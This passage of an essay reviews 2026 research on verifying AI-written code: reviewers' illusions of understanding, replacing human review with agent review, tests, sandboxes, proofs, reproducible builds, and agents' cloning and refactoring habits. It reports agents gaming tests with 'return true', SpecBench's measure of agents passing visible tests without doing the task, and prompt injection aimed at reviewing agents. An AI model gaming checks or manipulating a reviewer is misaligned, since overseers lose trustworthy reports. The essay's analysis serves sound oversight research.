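
### Code that nobody had to understand

All four arguments apply to human authors too, but in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that AI authorship makes misplaced trust more likely. Before AI, programmers had to understand unfamiliar code before they could change it successfully, which he calls a built-in "control gate". This gate no longer applies when an AI writes the change and it passes the automated tests. The person who approves the change may believe they understand it, and nothing will show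 them if they are wrong.

Reviewers may often overestimate how well they understand the code they read. Spinellis cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things such as sewing machines and photocopiers work far better than they do, and he expects the same with algorithms and software designs. Language models also produce the most probable continuation of a text, so even their faulty code tends to look right, whereas a human's mistake may stand out to someone who thinks differently. Abstraction could well add to the illusion, because a line such as `write_sheet(remove_private_fields(rows))` reads like an explanation of what happens but contains none of the steps.

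Reviewers may approve AI-written code that no person has understood. One objection is that they could always approve a colleague's code without understanding it, but the colleague had usually understood it.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent, running on the 2025 model GPT-4.1, that edited their code and showed them diffs to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

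Among students who used the chatbot, those who already knew more about web programming produced more accurate code. With the agent, nearly all students produced accurate code regardless of what they already knew, so a working program was no longer evidence that the student understood it. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically also tended to understand less.

Two details count against the most pessimistic reading. The students with the agent reported weaker understanding, so they were at least partly aware of the problem, although they still preferred working that way. They also did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not clearly worse on the fourth, which asked how the website would behave if a particular piece of code were different. That kind of question is probably the closest of the four to what a reviewer does, and the students could see that code when they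 answered.

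## The view that checks should test behaviour, not rely on reading

A reviewer's approval is weak evidence of what a program does if the reviewer may not understand the change. Some programmers conclude that reading should no longer be the main check. They would rather run the program, restrict what it can access or prove facts about it. They care less about how the code is divided, because they expect hardly anyone to read it.

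Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' code. But 56 per cent inspected diffs, and only 38 per cent relied on automated tests. The sample may not be typical of developers in general. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) thinks that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change, even before agents.

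### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents can now serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge within a team. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on reviews, and a change often waits more than a day for a useful response. An agent can read the changed files, the tests and the history of every function straight away.

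Most companies have responded to AI coding tools by having agents write code and people review it, which Monperrus calls a dead end. He argues that reviewers approve whatever looks right, and rush more as the queue grows. He would have an independent agent review each change, alongside automatic requirements such as security scans and a minimum level of testing. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

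Much of this is still reading, though by a machine, and Monperrus grants several objections to it. A person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, but a language model may silently approve it. He suggests requiring several agents to agree and training reviewing agents to abstain when uncertain. A reviewing model may also miss the flaws that a code-writing model from the same family tends to produce, because the two share blind spots. To address this, he suggests using models that specialise in security. Whoever submits a change can also include text meant to manipulate the reviewing agent, a problem he says nobody has fully solved.

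The evidence on shared blind spots is mixed. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions without running them. When Codex GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work, its share of correct solutions rose from 71.6 to 84.5 per cent, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7's share stayed at 91.4 per cent after it reviewed its own work but fell to 82.8 per cent when Codex reviewed it, so a second model is no improvement if it is the weaker programmer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that adding a different model caught more planted errors than repeating the same one, but could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

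The author did not try to hide anything from the reviewer in either experiment. Monperrus's paper has no experiment of its own, and the evidence it collects is mostly about ordinary defects. The paper makes a reasonable case that people are poor at checking routine changes, but its case that agents are good at catching sabotage is much weaker.

### Code that nobody can read in full

Bau (2026), in *Hunting Zombies*, treats a huge AI-written codebase as an interpretability problem. Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, which is hard because a network does too many calculations for anyone to follow. Bau argues that a large enough program is, as a whole, just as opaque, even though a programmer can read any line of it.

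He takes his example from a contest in which coding agents translate NetHack, a dungeon game with about 443,000 lines of code, into JavaScript. The judges replay 88 recorded games, half of them secret, and compare the screen with the original's after every keystroke. In one public game, a knight's pony bites and destroys a zombie, and two entries drew this scene perfectly. One, lockwo, calculated the damage, subtracted it from the zombie's hit points and removed the zombie when none were left. The other, Xeophon, had special code for saddled ponies that rolled the dice, ignored the results and deleted a zombie that still had all its hit points.

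Bau discovered this by reading, but he had to look in the right place among the 130,000 lines the agent had produced in five weeks. Owen Lockwood, the developer of lockwo, used a method that needs far less reading. He altered the original game to record hidden facts after every keystroke, such as each monster's position and hit points, and had the new version record the same facts. A separate program then reported the first difference. Xeophon's version would have failed this comparison as soon as the zombie disappeared. Bau wants people to focus on choosing which hidden facts must stay true and making them visible.

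This would catch a lot of code that only looks right, but it requires an original to compare with, which most new software doesn't have. It also covers only the facts someone chose to record. Checking the game against Lockwood's records could confirm the pony's strength without showing whether the game was also reading the player's private files.

### A security-critical parser that its owner rarely reads

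In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a project of his own that he runs this way. His AI assistant, Netclaw, asks a person before running a command on their computer, unless the command matches a pattern they have already approved. A component called ShellSyntaxTree splits each command into parts so Netclaw can compare it with those patterns. If it splits a command wrongly, Netclaw may run something nobody approved. Thousands of installations depend on this component, and Stannard rarely looks at its code.

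He thinks this is possible because the component has a narrow task. It works out how a command is built but doesn't judge whether the command is safe, and it stops with a warning when a command is too complex to analyse. Checking it is also quick, because it can process thousands of sample commands in under a minute. He runs Netclaw too, so he soon notices mistakes and adds them to the samples.

Stannard calls the project a rare exception and says people should read most AI-written code. He says applications with user data, secrets and connections to other systems are hard to verify with reasonable effort, and the web shop has all three. Many of his samples are based on commands that AI assistants actually issued, so they represent normal use well but are weaker evidence about commands designed to be misread.

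### Tests

Suppose the web shop has this export function and this automated test:

```python
def export_customers(start, end):
    rows = remove_private_fields(list_customers(start, end))
    save_copy(rows, "shared")
    return write_sheet(rows)

def test_export():
    sheet = export_customers("2026-03-01", "2026-03-31")
    assert sheet.names() == ["Ada", "Ben"]
    assert "card_number" not in sheet.columns()
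```

The test database has three customers, and two of them, Ada and Ben, belong in the March export. The test passes because the spreadsheet lists those two and has no card numbers. But the `save_copy` line also puts the customer list in a shared folder, which nobody asked for. The test runs that line, so a coverage report, which shows how much of the code the tests execute, would show 100 per cent for this function. The test misses the copy because it checks only what the function returns. A programmer could add a test that the folder stays empty, but only after thinking of the folder, and there are endless other things an export shouldn't do.

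Unwanted behaviour may also appear only for inputs that no test supplies. If a flaw affects a fraction *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests trigger it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For an accidental flaw that affects 1 per cent of date ranges, 300 tests give a chance of about 95 per cent. Ten years contain about 6.7 million possible date ranges, and if a flaw affects only one of them, 300 tests have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of triggering it. A saboteur can deliberately make a flaw this rare, although accidental flaws can be this rare too.

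Test suites have gaps even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent examined 20,375 solutions to programming problems that had been accepted as correct and confirmed bugs in 589 of them, about 3 per cent. Five agents together found at least 906 solutions with bugs. The result also supports testing behaviour, because the same agents could help to write better tests.

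Tests are less informative when whoever writes the code can see them. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents one set of tests to work towards, keeps another hidden and compares the pass rates. A large gap suggests that the agent satisfied the visible tests without really doing the task. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases, and deliberate cheating was less common.

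The AI team at the security company StrongDM banned people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recalls that agents then passed narrow tests with `return true`, which reports success whatever the input. The team now describes how customers would use the software, often keeps these descriptions outside the codebase, and runs the software against imitations of services such as Slack. It then uses a language model to estimate what share of the runs would satisfy a user. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology both writes the code and decides whether it works, and that it is unclear who is liable if the product fails.

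The rewrite of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, relied on tests at a much larger scale. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the tool from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, adding more than a million lines. Other agents reviewed the code, and Sumner, who also read a lot of it himself, merged it once the whole suite of about 60,000 tests passed on every platform. The team has fixed all 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the change and broke after it. One occurred because a necessary action was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the action ran in the developers' version but not in the users'.

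Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why tests that let so many bugs into the old code should be good enough for the new. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the tests would catch everything. Still, 19 known regressions in a million lines is an impressive result. Some people discount it because the agents had the old program to copy, but the programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, says this underrates the achievement. For an audit, the more important limitation is that the 19 are only the problems somebody noticed, and a well-made backdoor would cause no visible problem.

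### Limits on what a running program can reach

An operating system or a sandbox can stop a program from using files, networks or other programs without permission. Unlike a test, this restriction applies to every input, and nobody has to read the program to rely on it. If the shop's export is allowed only to read customer records and write to one output folder, the `save_copy` line fails the first time it runs because it tries to write somewhere else. This prevents the leak even though nobody thought to test for it.

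As with object capabilities, a program can still misuse the access it has, for instance by including everyone's date of birth in the accountant's file. The sandbox can also have bugs, or somebody may configure it too loosely.

Some limits depend on a person approving each exception, and careless approvals can easily weaken them. Wu and colleagues found that 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as internet access or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Such actions can do harm that leaves no trace in the code, so a careful review of the diff would not catch it.

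### Machine-checked proofs

Programmers have given up reading machine-written code before. Ferris and Bonilla (2026) recount in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* that compilers for early languages such as Fortran produced too many machine instructions for people to inspect. Over the following decades, computer scientists developed standard test suites, automatic comparisons between compilers, and compilers with mathematical proofs of correctness. Ferris and Bonilla add that the analogy with coding agents is limited, because an agent has to guess at vague requests and may change its own tests.

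A proof that code meets its specification can cover every possible input. Somebody writes the specification in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof is valid. It doesn't matter who wrote the code or the proof, since a saboteur's proof has to pass the same checker.

Let *f* be the shop's `remove_private_fields` function, *T* any table of customers and *P* the list of private fields. A specification could require that the columns of *f*(*T*) are exactly those of *T* minus those in *P*, with their contents unchanged. This is better than requiring only that *f*(*T*) has no column from *P*, because a function that always returns an empty table would satisfy that. Requiring every other column to survive unchanged would rule out that function, but *f* could still put the card numbers in a new column under another heading.

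Once this is proved, the function can't drop customers and, if card numbers are on the list, can't return them in a column of their own. If the list leaves out dates of birth, the proof still succeeds and the newsletter feature still receives them. The specification also covers only what the function returns, so saving a secret copy would not violate it. Specifications can cover such side effects, but someone has to include them.

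### Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling

Testing the source code or proving it correct is little help if the release was built from different code, as happened with xz. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets the same file, bit for bit. Developers achieve this by removing anything that varies between builds, such as the time of day. Several people can then build the program separately and compare their results with the official release. A match is good evidence that the release comes from the stated source, and any difference needs explaining.

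This check doesn't detect a backdoor in the source code, since everyone reproduces it faithfully. It also doesn't detect a backdoor inserted by a compiler they all use, which is the attack Thompson described. David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling addresses that attack by using a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *S* and the second compiler *T*. The checker first compiles *S* with *T*, which gives a new compiler, *A*₁. *A*₁ should do the same job as *A*, but its instructions differ because *T* translates in its own way. The checker then compiles *S* again with *A*₁, which gives *A*₂.

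If *A* came from *S*, then *A*₂ should be identical to *A*, because two compilers that do the same job have translated the same text. If *A* contains a backdoor that is absent from *S*, *A*₂ will differ from *A*, unless *T* inserts the same backdoor. The method requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved that the reasoning holds and demonstrated it on GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

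Both methods confirm that a program matches its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. They make reading the source more worthwhile, because the reader can be surer that it is the code people will run. They are therefore an odd fit for the view that checks should rely less on reading.

### Judgement calls in the checks themselves

The main objection to the behavioural view is that somebody must use judgement to decide what the program should do. If the shop's owner asks for an export of customers between two dates, somebody must decide whether to include customers who have since closed their accounts or cancelled their orders. Programmers often discover such questions only while writing the code. An agent may settle them without telling anyone, so the answers appear only in the code. A saboteur can choose the harmful answer to any question the specification leaves open, and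 the program will still pass every check.

Supporters can point out that people find and correct mistakes as they use the results, though this catches only mistakes that affect something people measure. People also look less hard for bugs when they like the result. In AI safety research, for example, a scoring error that makes a method look effective could pass every test and help to justify releasing an unsafe model.

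An exact translation of even a tiny function can depend on what the original programmer expected to happen, which the code doesn't record. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) discusses a function that adds 1 to a whole number, translated from C to Python. In C, adding 1 to the largest number the program can store has no defined result, while in Python it simply gives a larger number. None of the leading models at the time noticed the difference.

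The check can also be wrong. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an agent that had to rebuild an application from recordings of the original. One recording captured an animated counter partway through its count, at "104+", and the agent wrote "104+" into the page as fixed text.

Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform where checks failed without anyone noticing. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering. Agents wrote and reviewed the code, and she tried out each change before approving it. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report left missing checks out of its pass rate. She began testing the checks by recreating a failure to see whether the right one caught it. This is a sensible precaution for any team, but it works only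 for failures that somebody has thought of.

The blogger ezyang takes a middle position in *Read Less, Steer More*, arguing that programmers who want to understand every line should direct the agent closely and make it justify anything odd, so that the result is almost their own code and easy to read. This may well preserve one person's understanding, but it does little to help an auditor who reads the code a year later.

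### Where these checks need modules

Although this view gives structure a smaller role, limits and proofs still need to apply to clearly bounded parts of the code. If the whole web shop runs in one sandbox, that sandbox has to allow everything any part of the shop needs. The support page needs customer records and the payment feature needs the internet, so the export can access both. To give the export narrower permissions, developers have to run it separately and have other features use it through an interface. As with object capabilities, an auditor looking for leaks then has fewer modules to read.

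Proofs are also more practical for small parts with clear interfaces. The specification of `remove_private_fields` is short because the function takes one table and returns another. A single proof covers every feature that calls it, whereas if each feature had its own copy, each copy would need a proof. If other code could change the list of private fields while the function was running, the proof would also have to account for that code.

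Stannard's project also depends on a boundary. ShellSyntaxTree handles one narrow question and Netclaw handles approval, so Stannard can write down the right answer for thousands of commands. If the same code also determined what was safe, the right answer would often be a matter of opinion.

Module boundaries that aren't enforced when the code runs don't help with these checks. If the shop runs all its modules in one process with the same permissions, a sandbox applies the same limits to the newsletter and the payment system.

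## Whether AI agents write modular, reused code

The arguments for and against structure apply only if a program has modules and shared helpers, and AI agents don't always write code that way. An agent may write a new function instead of calling an existing one that does the same thing, and when it adds a feature to its own code, it tends to enlarge functions that are already large. Some of the newest models duplicate far less code than their predecessors, but they still put a lot of a program's logic into a few big functions.

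### Clones in pull requests

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests by agents with pull requests by people. They took 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects from AIDev, a 2025 collection covering five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Looking for code clones takes a lot of computing, so they checked for clones only in the 617 pull requests from crewAI, the project with the most pull requests in the collection.

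If an agent pastes a function into a second file, a text search will find the copy. Huang and colleagues expected agents to do something harder to detect, which is to write a function from scratch that does the same job as an existing one in different words. They therefore had a model convert each function into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that code with similar meaning gets similar numbers. The similarity of two functions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A pull request's score is the highest similarity between any function *f* that it adds and any function *g* that the project already had:

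score = max cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*))

Suppose an agent adds two functions to the web shop. One draws a sales chart, and its closest match in the existing code has a similarity of 0.2. The other, `strip_sensitive_columns`, has a similarity of 0.8 with `remove_private_fields` because it does much the same thing. The pull request scores 0.8, the higher of the two values. Huang and colleagues excluded functions that the author had only moved or renamed, because a diff also shows those as new code.

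The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a ratio of 1.87. The score measures only how close the closest match is, so this doesn't mean that agents wrote 87 per cent more clones. The paper doesn't explain how it scored pull requests that add no functions. If they counted as zero, agents could have a higher average partly because they add functions more often. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that agents reused less code than people in one project, but weak evidence of how much less.

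On simpler measures, the agents' work resembled people's. The agents added about 24 lines on average, compared with 23 for people, and almost no changes by either group were very complex.

Reviewers seemed gentler with agents than with people. Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort the review comments on the full set of pull requests by emotion. Most comments on both groups' pull requests were neutral, but people's drew a larger share of anger, disgust, fear and surprise, while agents' drew more joy and sadness. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. But reviewers may simply see little point in being angry with a machine, and the model was trained on ordinary English, so it may misclassify technical remarks. The researchers did not check whether reviewers had noticed the clones.

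Clones give an auditor more to read, as with the twelve copies of the staff check. Clones that are written differently are harder to audit than exact copies. A tool can confirm that twelve copies are identical, but an auditor has to work out separately what `strip_sensitive_columns` does. An auditor who lists everything that calls `remove_private_fields` would also miss the features that use `strip_sensitive_columns` instead.

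### Programs that agents extend themselves

Clones and oversized functions often build up over many changes, which a single pull request can't show. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend them repeatedly, using 36 problems with 196 stages in total. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

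At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only what the program should do when someone uses it, so the agent decides how to divide the code.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are clones or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity in its most complex functions. The erosion measure uses cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a function. This count is roughly one plus the number of decisions such as `if`. A function with complexity *c* and *s* lines has a "mass" of *c* × √*s*. Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

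Suppose the web shop has a small tool for importing orders, with three small functions and a main function. The small functions each have a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, or 48 together. The main function has a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 12 × √36 = 72, and erosion is 72/120, or 0.6. Now the owner wants the tool to handle refunds. If the agent adds this to the main function, and that function grows to a complexity of 20 and 64 lines, its mass becomes 160 and erosion rises to 160/208, or 0.77. If the agent instead writes a separate refund function with a complexity of 8 and 25 lines, the new function has a mass of 40 and erosion falls to 72/160, or 0.45.

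The agents mostly let their large functions grow. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven pairs of nearly identical branches instead of a helper function.

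Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects and treated most of their history as human work. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Hobby projects did about as well as famous ones, so the gap doesn't come only from comparing agents with the best maintainers. Erosion also grew about five times as fast in the agents' code, but that comparison is less reliable because each stage of the benchmark adds a whole feature, while the human figure comes from randomly chosen points in a project's history, with any amount of work between them.

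The standard prompt told agents only to solve the specification. When the researchers added a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Code started out better but still usually got worse from stage to stage. GPT-5.5 also passed every test at fewer stages, down from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. An owner can therefore get much tidier code by asking for it, but the code may be less correct.

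High erosion removes much of the benefit of modules for an auditor. If every command passes through one 240-line function, the auditor has to read that function to check any of them, and follow many paths through it. The code is at least in one place, and the auditor has to trust fewer function names to be accurate. Low erosion doesn't guarantee good modules, because an agent could reduce it by splitting a long function at arbitrary points.

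### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund *SlopCode Bench*, runs a leaderboard for it that includes models released since the paper. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before and during its work.

| Code by | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Cloned lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 0.76 | 0.48 | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.2% |
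| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.9% |
| Open-source projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

Cloning has clearly declined in these models, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting was less verbose than the average open-source project. Erosion has improved less. More effort helped Opus 5.5 a great deal but quadrupled the cost of each stage. Progress is uneven, since GPT-6 Sol at extra high effort had the most cloned lines of any entry, at 20 per cent. The leaderboard has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

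A second benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, also assesses whether a working solution is well designed. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8 per cent of the tasks, but only 15.9 per cent with solutions that also met the benchmark's standards of design and taste. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 46.5 and 29.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion of the 15 models in Orlanski and colleagues' paper, so code can score well on that measure, which is based on counts of paths and lines, and still fall short on design.

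### What agents choose to tidy

Programmers usually remove clones and oversized functions by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Agents refactor often, but they seldom seem to do it to remove clones.

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits that agents had made to Java projects in AIDev. OpenAI Codex made 89 per cent of the commits. Among the openly declared refactorings, the two most common operations were renaming a variable and changing a variable's type. A language model judged the main purpose of each commit with declared refactorings, using the commit's description and the refactorings in it. The main purpose was removing duplication in 1.1 per cent of the agents' commits, compared with 13.7 per cent for people, and making code reusable in 4.6 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent for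 people.

The human figures come from older research on Microsoft developers, so they are not strictly comparable with the agents' figures. The model also labelled more than half of the agents' commits "maintainability", a broad category that may include some removal of duplicated code. But the measured results were also modest, with a median change of zero in the number of known design problems. Agents did better when they reorganised whole functions or classes, for instance by splitting a class in two, than when they renamed things.

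*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) looked at 438 pull requests from the same collection, again mostly by Codex. According to an automatic quality tool, modularity improved in only 71 of 747 commits, or 9.5 per cent. The tool doesn't separate code that got worse from code that stayed the same, and many changes were too small to affect modularity. Maintainers accepted 73.5 per cent of the pull requests.

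A refactoring shouldn't change what code does, so reviewers may be tempted to approve it without checking closely. In the same data, 4.7 per cent of the files gained warnings from a security scanner. Most of the warnings were about risky habits rather than serious vulnerabilities, but maintainers merged 27 pull requests that introduced such warnings.

### Refactorings mixed into other changes

Suppose the shop's export leaves out customers who signed up on the last day of the period. An agent fixes this and also renames a variable:

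```diff
- rows = list_customers(start, end)
- rows = remove_private_fields(rows)
- return write_sheet(rows)
+ records = list_customers(start, end + one_day)
+ records = remove_private_fields(records)
+ return write_sheet(records)
```

Only the first pair of lines changes what the program does, but the diff marks all three as changed, so the reviewer has to compare every pair. In a 40-line function, the same renaming could surround one real change with dozens of harmless ones. Moved code is even harder to review, because the diff shows the old lines as removed in one place and the new lines as added in another, possibly in a different file. Baum and colleagues' reviewers found a smaller share of the flaws in larger changes, and a mixed change is larger than it needs to be, so it can hide deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones.

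If the agent submitted the renaming separately, a tool could check that nothing else had changed, and the reviewer would have one pair of lines to consider. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that developers require this separation. In their data, 36.6 per cent of the agents' refactorings were in commits that the researchers did not count as declared refactoring. The true share of unannounced refactorings may well be higher, because the words they treated as declaring a refactoring include "fix" and "add", which programmers also use for many other kinds of change.

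People also mix refactoring into other changes, perhaps more than agents do. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,691 patches (proposed fixes) that agents wrote for 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. None of the requests was mainly about refactoring, but 36.7 per cent of the human solutions included some, compared with 21.4 per cent of the agents' patches. People averaged 1.75 refactorings per patch and agents 0.66. People most often moved lines into a new function, which tends to make code more modular, while agents most often gave a name to part of a calculation.

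The agents used 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may behave differently. The software that ran the model also mattered. Patches averaged 1.19 refactorings with SWE-agent and 0.26 with OpenHands, although both give the model a lot of freedom.

Some cases are much worse than the average. Tian and colleagues describe one from outside their sample, in which an agent asked to delete three lines of unused code changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. No reviewer could check that change properly, but it is easy to reject. A fix with one or two needless refactorings is more likely to get through review. Patches with refactorings were also less likely to compile, or turn into a program the computer can run, but Tian and colleagues found no clear link between refactoring and whether a patch solved the problem.

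### Refactoring on request

If agents don't refactor much on their own, users can ask them to. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a simulated user asks for more refactoring ten times in a row without ever saying what is wrong. Codex and Claude Code were given 60 Java programs that were already in good shape: 50 short textbook algorithms and 10 student projects with high marks. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, and Codex on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 or the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

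The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, although most of the improvement came in the first turn and later edits added little. On the algorithms, the lines a model changed before it first stopped editing totalled between 8 times (Sonnet 4.6) and 31 times (GPT-5.4) the length of the original program. On the longer student projects, the total was between half and nine-tenths of the original length.

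These agents split code into more parts. On average, GPT-5.5 moved code into a new function or class 22.6 times per student project and merged such a part back 0.1 times. Opus 4.8 averaged 7.2 and 0.2. But coupling, the number of other classes that each class depends on, rose as the editing continued. An auditor would have more modules to choose from but could skip fewer of them, because each depended on more of the others.

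Jiang and colleagues chose a user who keeps asking for edits as a worst case, and an agent that keeps editing for such a user is arguably doing its job. But they saw the same behaviour when the simulated user gave specific directions, as an expert would, and when the code was a large project such as Elasticsearch. They did not check whether the programs still worked afterwards.

Asking for readable code can backfire in a similar way. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) examined 403 commits to Python projects in which agents said they were making code clearer. The code got longer in 71.5 per cent of the commits. It got more complex in 42.7 per cent and less complex in 9.7 per cent. Some of the extra lines were comments, which may well help a reader, and the researchers measured the code but did not ask anyone to read it.

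Constant rewriting also makes audits go out of date sooner. Once an agent has reorganised a module, an auditor's approval of the old version is weak evidence about the new one, even if the agent meant to preserve its behaviour. Sealing audited components, as Jackson proposes, would prevent this, provided that something stops the agent from editing them.

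## Whether splitting code into named parts helps people understand it

In experiments so far, splitting code into named parts has helped readers understand some programs and hindered them with others. Researchers can test this by giving readers the same program in two forms, one as a single block and one divided into named parts. An owner who asks an agent for shorter functions usually expects them to be easier to read, and these results suggest they may not be.

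### Eight small Java programs

In *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026), da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 Brazilian undergraduates, who had used Java for a year on average, as they read short Java programs and worked out what each would print. Each program did one small calculation. Half of the programs had the calculation in the main block, and in the rest the researchers had moved it into a method (Java's term for a function) with a descriptive name. Each student read four programs of each kind and never saw both versions of the same program.

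The simplest program calculates the area of a square. Inline, this takes one line:

```java
int area = side * side;
```

With a separate method, the reader has to connect two places:

```java
static int calculateSquareArea(int side) {
    return side * side;
}

int area = calculateSquareArea(side);
```

The table gives the median time that students spent looking at the lines that differed between the two versions.

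| Calculation | Inline | Separate method | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a square | 2.5 s | 6.9 s | +166.9% | yes |
| Sum of the numbers up to a limit | 8.8 s | 21.6 s | +146.2% | yes |
| Whether a number is even | 4.7 s | 9.8 s | +108.4% | yes |
| Count of multiples of three | 24.6 s | 37.5 s | +52.4% | no |
| Number of digits | 34.5 s | 26.0 s | −24.7% | no |
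| Next prime number | 121.2 s | 53.9 s | −55.5% | no |
| Highest grade in a list | 77.7 s | 23.7 s | −70.0% | yes |
| Factorial | 62.2 s | 13.1 s | −78.8% | yes |

The calculation fits on one line in all three programs where the separate method clearly slowed students down. Code like `side * side` is already simple, so the method only adds a second place to look. The two programs with a clear improvement both contain a loop. The line counts for the web shop's staff check fit this pattern, since sharing a one-line check did not save the auditor any reading.

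The harm looks larger in percentages than in seconds. The 166.9 per cent increase was about four seconds, while the 78.8 per cent decrease was 49 seconds. Over all eight programs, students spent 12.8 per cent less time on these lines when the code was in methods, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They also needed slightly fewer attempts to get the answers right, an average of 4.7 for four programs compared with 5.2 without methods.

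### What the name contributes

In the inline factorial program, students looked back and forth between the top of the loop and the line inside it almost three times as often as tracing the calculation required. With a separate method, they did this about half as often. Much of the difference probably came from the name. A student who sees `calculateFactorial` and the number 5 can work out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 without following the loop. One participant reported using only a method's name and its input. This is quick, but it is a poor way to audit because the reader hasn't checked what the method does.

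Moving code into a method also gives it a name, and da Costa and colleagues accept that their experiment can't fully separate the two effects. A "factorial" comment above the loop might have helped just as much. They also cite an experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues, in which 72 professional C# programmers found defects 19 per cent faster when variable names were full words instead of letters or abbreviations. This suggests that good names can help people find defects even when nobody changes how the code is divided.

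In interviews afterwards, the students mentioned checking a method's code rather than relying on its name in 22 cases, and not needing to check in three. One said, "You cannot always trust the code others wrote." Their eyes kept moving between the call and the method, although the researchers had chosen the names carefully and tested them on other students first. Da Costa and colleagues treat this as a drawback of separate methods. It is one for someone predicting an output, but an auditor should check the code behind a name. Checking was also easy here because the call and the method were on the same screen. In the web shop, checking `remove_private_fields` means opening another file, and reviewers may well do that less often.

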